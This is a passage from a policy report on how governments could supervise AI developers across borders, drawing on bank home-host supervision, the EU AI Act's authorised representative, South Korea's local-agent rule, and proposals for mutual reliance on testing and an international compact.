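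Even the plan for supervising a handful of firms may eventually need more staff than it has. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's, alongside specialists who test the models. It expects the government can maintain the expertise, but probably can't examine every developer continuously in every area as the number of developers grows. It would bring in accredited private verifiers once enough good ones existed, while officials kept doing a share of the examinations in every area so they could still check the verifiers' work.

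Hiring may be the tighter limit at first. Anthropic's revenue over the past year was more than $6.6 million per employee, so it can outbid a government for almost anyone. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers. A supervisor that could offer those terms to only 40 people could form two full teams or ten small ones. Each small team might know a developer like B well but hardly know a developer like A at all.

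## What happens when developer, model and users are in different countries?

A supervisor cannot send examiners into an office in another country without permission. Developers A and B are based in the supervisor's country, but Developer C is abroad, and its model is available to anyone with an internet connection. Bank supervisors have long divided cross-border supervision between the authority where a bank is based (the home supervisor) and the authorities where it does business (the host supervisors). This approach relies on the bank having something in each country that officials can inspect or close, but an AI developer may have nothing like that in a country where people use its model.

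### Home and host supervisors

The home supervisor examines the whole banking group, including its foreign parts. BIS contrasts this consolidated supervision with solo supervision, which covers a single legal entity. If a bank has lent to the same property company from offices in four countries, each host country's supervisor sees one moderate loan, and only the home supervisor can see the total.

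A host country's power over a foreign bank depends on the legal form of the bank's local business. A branch is part of the foreign bank, but a subsidiary is a separate company with its own capital and board. The host can supervise or close a subsidiary much as it would a domestic bank.

Under the international standard that Better Regulation reproduces, home and host supervisors share information and cooperate. For a large bank, they usually do this through a college, which BIS defines as a set of ongoing relationships that includes calls and e-mails as well as meetings. The Basel Committee's *Progress report on the implementation of principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2017) says that colleges had struggled to share information, assess risks jointly and prepare for crises, but had improved since 2015. Supervisors' interests conflict on these tasks. For example, a home supervisor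 that warns the hosts about a weak bank may prompt them to lock up cash in its local subsidiaries, which weakens the rest of the group.

The system failed badly at the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which authorities in several countries closed in July 1991 after years of fraud. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. Luxembourg was nominally the home supervisor but had very little of the business. Several authorities had formed a college for BCCI in the late 1980s, but none of them was effectively responsible for the whole group. The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with minimum standards. They require every international bank to have a home authority capable of supervising the entire group, and the home and host authorities must both consent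 before the bank opens in a new country. A host that finds the home supervision inadequate can restrict the bank or keep it out.

A host country can also require a foreign firm to operate through a subsidiary. Silicon Valley Bank converted its British branch into a subsidiary in August 2022 because the branch's deposits had exceeded the level the Prudential Regulation Authority normally accepts. When the American parent failed seven months later, the Bank of England sold the British subsidiary to HSBC for £1 over a weekend, and customers kept their money. Requiring subsidiaries is costly for banks, because capital they must keep in one country cannot easily absorb losses in another.

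### What can a host authority hold to account?

A bank normally needs a licence in a country to take deposits from households there, but an AI developer needs only a website to serve users there. C could serve a million people in South Korea from data centres abroad, without a Korean office or employee.

Forcing C to set up a local subsidiary would achieve less than the same requirement does in banking. Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary had its own loans and deposits, so it could keep operating after its parent failed. C's subsidiary would probably be a sales office, and the weights and the people who trained the model would stay abroad. Officials would gain some assets to seize and staff to question, but the staff might know little about the model.

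A developer's home authorities have much more direct access to it than foreign authorities do. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* relays a report that China's internet regulator sent officials to both companies' offices to interview executives and staff. They wanted to know whether the companies had leaked sensitive Chinese data by routing users' prompts through Anthropic's Claude. A foreign authority worried about the hacking skills of the same companies' models could not have made that visit, and had no reason to expect Chinese officials to raise its concerns.

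A host country can still cut off a foreign developer's service. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The order concerned DeepSeek's own service, and Italians could still download the weights of its models.

If Developer B were abroad, a host would not have even this option, because B has no service to block. But B's model could still do harm in the host's country. AI models reportedly targeted an Australian government website during testing, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A government can suffer this kind of harm even if no one in its country is the developer's customer.

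### The EU's authorised representative

Before a developer from outside the EU puts a general-purpose model on the market there, it must give a written mandate to an authorised representative based in the EU. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps the documents for ten years, and supplies information when the Commission's AI Office makes a reasoned request. Officials can deal with the representative instead of the developer. The representative must end the mandate if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, and must immediately tell the AI Office why.

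This last duty makes the representative report on the developer, but it is badly placed to do so because it may know only what the developer sends it. Article 54 also does not make the representative pay the developer's fines.

The EU has more leverage through access to its market. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. The maximum fine for C would be €15 million, about a tenth of its yearly revenue, but collecting it from a company with no European assets could be difficult.

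In 2026 the Commission mostly used the milder powers. Mondaq reports that one set of the Commission's August requests for information went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from the requests that the office now expects developers to have appointed a representative. Mätzler's firm sells representation services, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the law clearly requires the appointment.

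*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, including how much compute they used. C would escape the presumption of systemic risk by reporting less than a fifth of its true figure, and no European official has a right to enter its data centre to check.

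### South Korea's local agent

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A foreign AI company without an office in the country must name a local agent if it passes any of the three thresholds listed in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

| Measure | Threshold | Does Developer C pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue in the previous year | 1 trillion won ($662m) | No, it had $150m |
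| Revenue from AI services in the previous year | 10 billion won ($6.6m) | Yes, if its worldwide AI revenue counts |
| Average daily users in Korea in the last three months of the year | 1 million | Only if enough of its 40 million users are Korean |

The duty to appoint a local representative may also apply to a company that the government has fined for ignoring a suspension or corrective order. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named the two American companies as likely to need one.

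Korea's low threshold for AI revenue covers C, which American laws mostly miss. But officials could question C's agent mainly about matters such as whether C tells users that they are dealing with AI, because Korea's extra safety duties for the most advanced systems start at 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the compute that C used.

The Korean government has also barely tested the law. The International Trade Administration says the science ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life. Fines are capped at 30 million won, or about $20,300, and apply only to companies that ignore a corrective order, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. C earns that much in a little over an hour, so it has little financial reason to do what officials ask, even though they can contact it through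 its agent.

The main objection to the thresholds is that they single out foreign companies by size. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, proposes removing the revenue and user tests and applying the stricter oversight only to systems that officials designate as high-impact. This would exempt a company whose product only drafts e-mails from that oversight. But officials might then have nobody to contact about a dangerous general-purpose model until someone put it to a designated use.

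### Developer C's weights on someone else's servers

Suppose C has uploaded its weights to a public website run by a company in a third country. Testers in the EU then discover that the model can break into hospital networks. The Commission asks C to withdraw the model, and C cooperates fully. It closes its own service to Europeans, and the website deletes the file. By then thousands of people have copies that C can do nothing about, so the AI Act's term "recall" fits a published model much less well than it fits a faulty car.

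C's licence would affect who is responsible in the EU. When a developer releases a model outside the EU and another company builds it into a product for the EU market, the original developer normally counts as the model's provider, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, the company that built the product becomes the provider instead.

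If 40 of the 300 small companies that build on C's model sold their products in Europe, C would by default be the provider for all of them. C could pass that role to the 40 companies by adding one sentence to its licence. Each would then have to assess the systemic risks of a model it did not train, and a company with ten employees could hardly do so properly. The Commission could enforce the rules against these 40 companies, but none of them could fix the model. The rule might still help by discouraging cautious businesses from using a model whose developer accepts no responsibility for it in Europe.

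South Korea's law also covers local businesses that use AI in their own products and services, as IAPP explains, so officials there could go directly to a Korean company that built on C's weights. That company would first have to know whose model it was using. Hodge (2026) reports in *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* that regulators are concerned companies may be taking on risks unknowingly, because "open-source" software they adopt may rely heavily on Chinese AI.

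The table compares how far a host's rules could reach, depending on who is running C's model.

| Who runs the model | Rule on the firm | Rule on the model | Rule on the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, through its own online service | Can demand information from C, or block it if it refuses | Can require fixes or end the service | Reaches C's local business customers |
| A foreign cloud company | Reaches C, which may have no control over the copy | Works only if the cloud company needs access to the host's market | Reaches local business customers |
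| A local company, on its own computers | Can influence only C's next model | Can ban the model from products on sale | Reaches the company directly |
| A criminal, on a private computer | No effect on the copy | Could make possession illegal, but copies are hard to find | Punishes the crime afterwards |

A host can enforce rules on deployment most easily, because the hospital or bank is in its own country. But the hospital usually cannot fix a flaw in the model. C could fix it in its next model, and a rule on the firm is the only one of the three that could make C test that model before publishing it. To enforce that rule, the host would need C's cooperation or help from C's home government.

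### Relying on the home authority's tests

Repeating every test in every country would waste scarce examiners. If ten countries each tested nine frontier models, and each test took one examiner a year, they would need 90 examiners. If each model's home authority did the test and shared the result, nine would be enough. The other countries could then use their own examiners to check what a home authority is likely to miss, such as whether filters that work in English also work in Korean.

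Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) recommend something similar for Britain in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, which reports on an expert meeting at Oxford about a planned British law that Parliament has still not passed. They want British officials to rely on credible assurances from foreign authorities where possible, but to keep a power to act directly in an emergency. The law would cover a foreign company if its systems could foreseeably do serious harm in Britain.

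That test would cover Developer B, which is foreign and has no British users. But legal coverage would not give officials access to B's offices, and a British order would have little effect if B had no staff or assets in Britain. The Oxford group suggests offering open-weight developers such as C free evaluations and safety certificates as an incentive. C might well accept, since a certificate could help it win cautious customers. A developer that expected to do badly in the evaluations would probably decline.

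Reliance works only if the home authority is competent and looks for the harms that the host cares about. CSIS notes that American state laws concentrate on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, while the EU also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. An American test might therefore satisfy the EU on cyberattacks but leave manipulation and rights violations unexamined. The home authority may also have too little money. The US government's testing centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If Britain relied on that centre, it would depend on a much smaller tester than its own for most of the leading models.

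After BCCI, bank supervisors responded to this problem by letting host countries turn away banks with inadequate home supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a stronger version for AI, in which an international agency would check each country's regime and countries without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. Losing access to those chips would be a serious threat to any country that wanted to train frontier models. But the plan depends on dangerous models continuing to need enormous amounts of compute, and Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if training methods improved significantly. Moonshot has since matched Grok 4 with far less compute. A chip ban would also do nothing about weights already public.

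### Secrets, security and unequal access

Each additional authority that receives a developer's secrets increases the risk of a leak. If ten authorities each had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be almost 10%. Article 55 of the AI Act requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but that does not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking in. Developers therefore have a good argument for sharing test results widely and restricting access to weights to very few places, although a host that sees only results has to trust whoever ran the tests.

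National security concerns have already disrupted cooperation between close allies. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An American official quoted by Mint said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and that officials wanted to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time it had excluded the institute from such tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials reportedly saw signs of a wider protectionist shift. But the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

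The American reason is sensible, because a model that can find flaws in government software is dangerous whoever has it until the flaws are fixed. The disadvantage to the host depends on timing. If American officials tested the model for 30 days and the developer released it on day 31, British testers would get it at the same time as attackers in Britain. Giving allies a fixed period to test the model between the American tests and its release would address much of the objection, though it would delay the developer.

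Countries without a testing institute are worse off because they have little to offer in return for access. The developer's home government can also withdraw a product from their citizens without consulting them, as happened in June with the export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A college of AI supervisors could leave these countries in the same position if only governments with strong institutes had seats.

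### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four principles: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI must serve the public good. Burnham also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise, which could help those without testers of their own. He said the institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion.

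The principles do not specify who would do the checking. A home-country authority, a host-country authority, a private auditor or an international body could each supply the independent experts, but their access to a company like C would differ greatly. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board, and Uuk reports that the open letter to EU leaders backed it. Such a board could assign the work if governments first agreed to let it.

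American agreement to a pact matters most, because the leading developers are American, and it is also the hardest to get. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Uuk describes European hopes that the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections will make a pact easier, but Congress cannot sign one for the president.

Burnham wants the G20 to agree the compact at its November 2027 summit, but acknowledged that the world could not wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Open models have recently trailed the best closed models by four to ten months. If that gap persists, anyone will be able to download models as capable as today's strongest before the summit.
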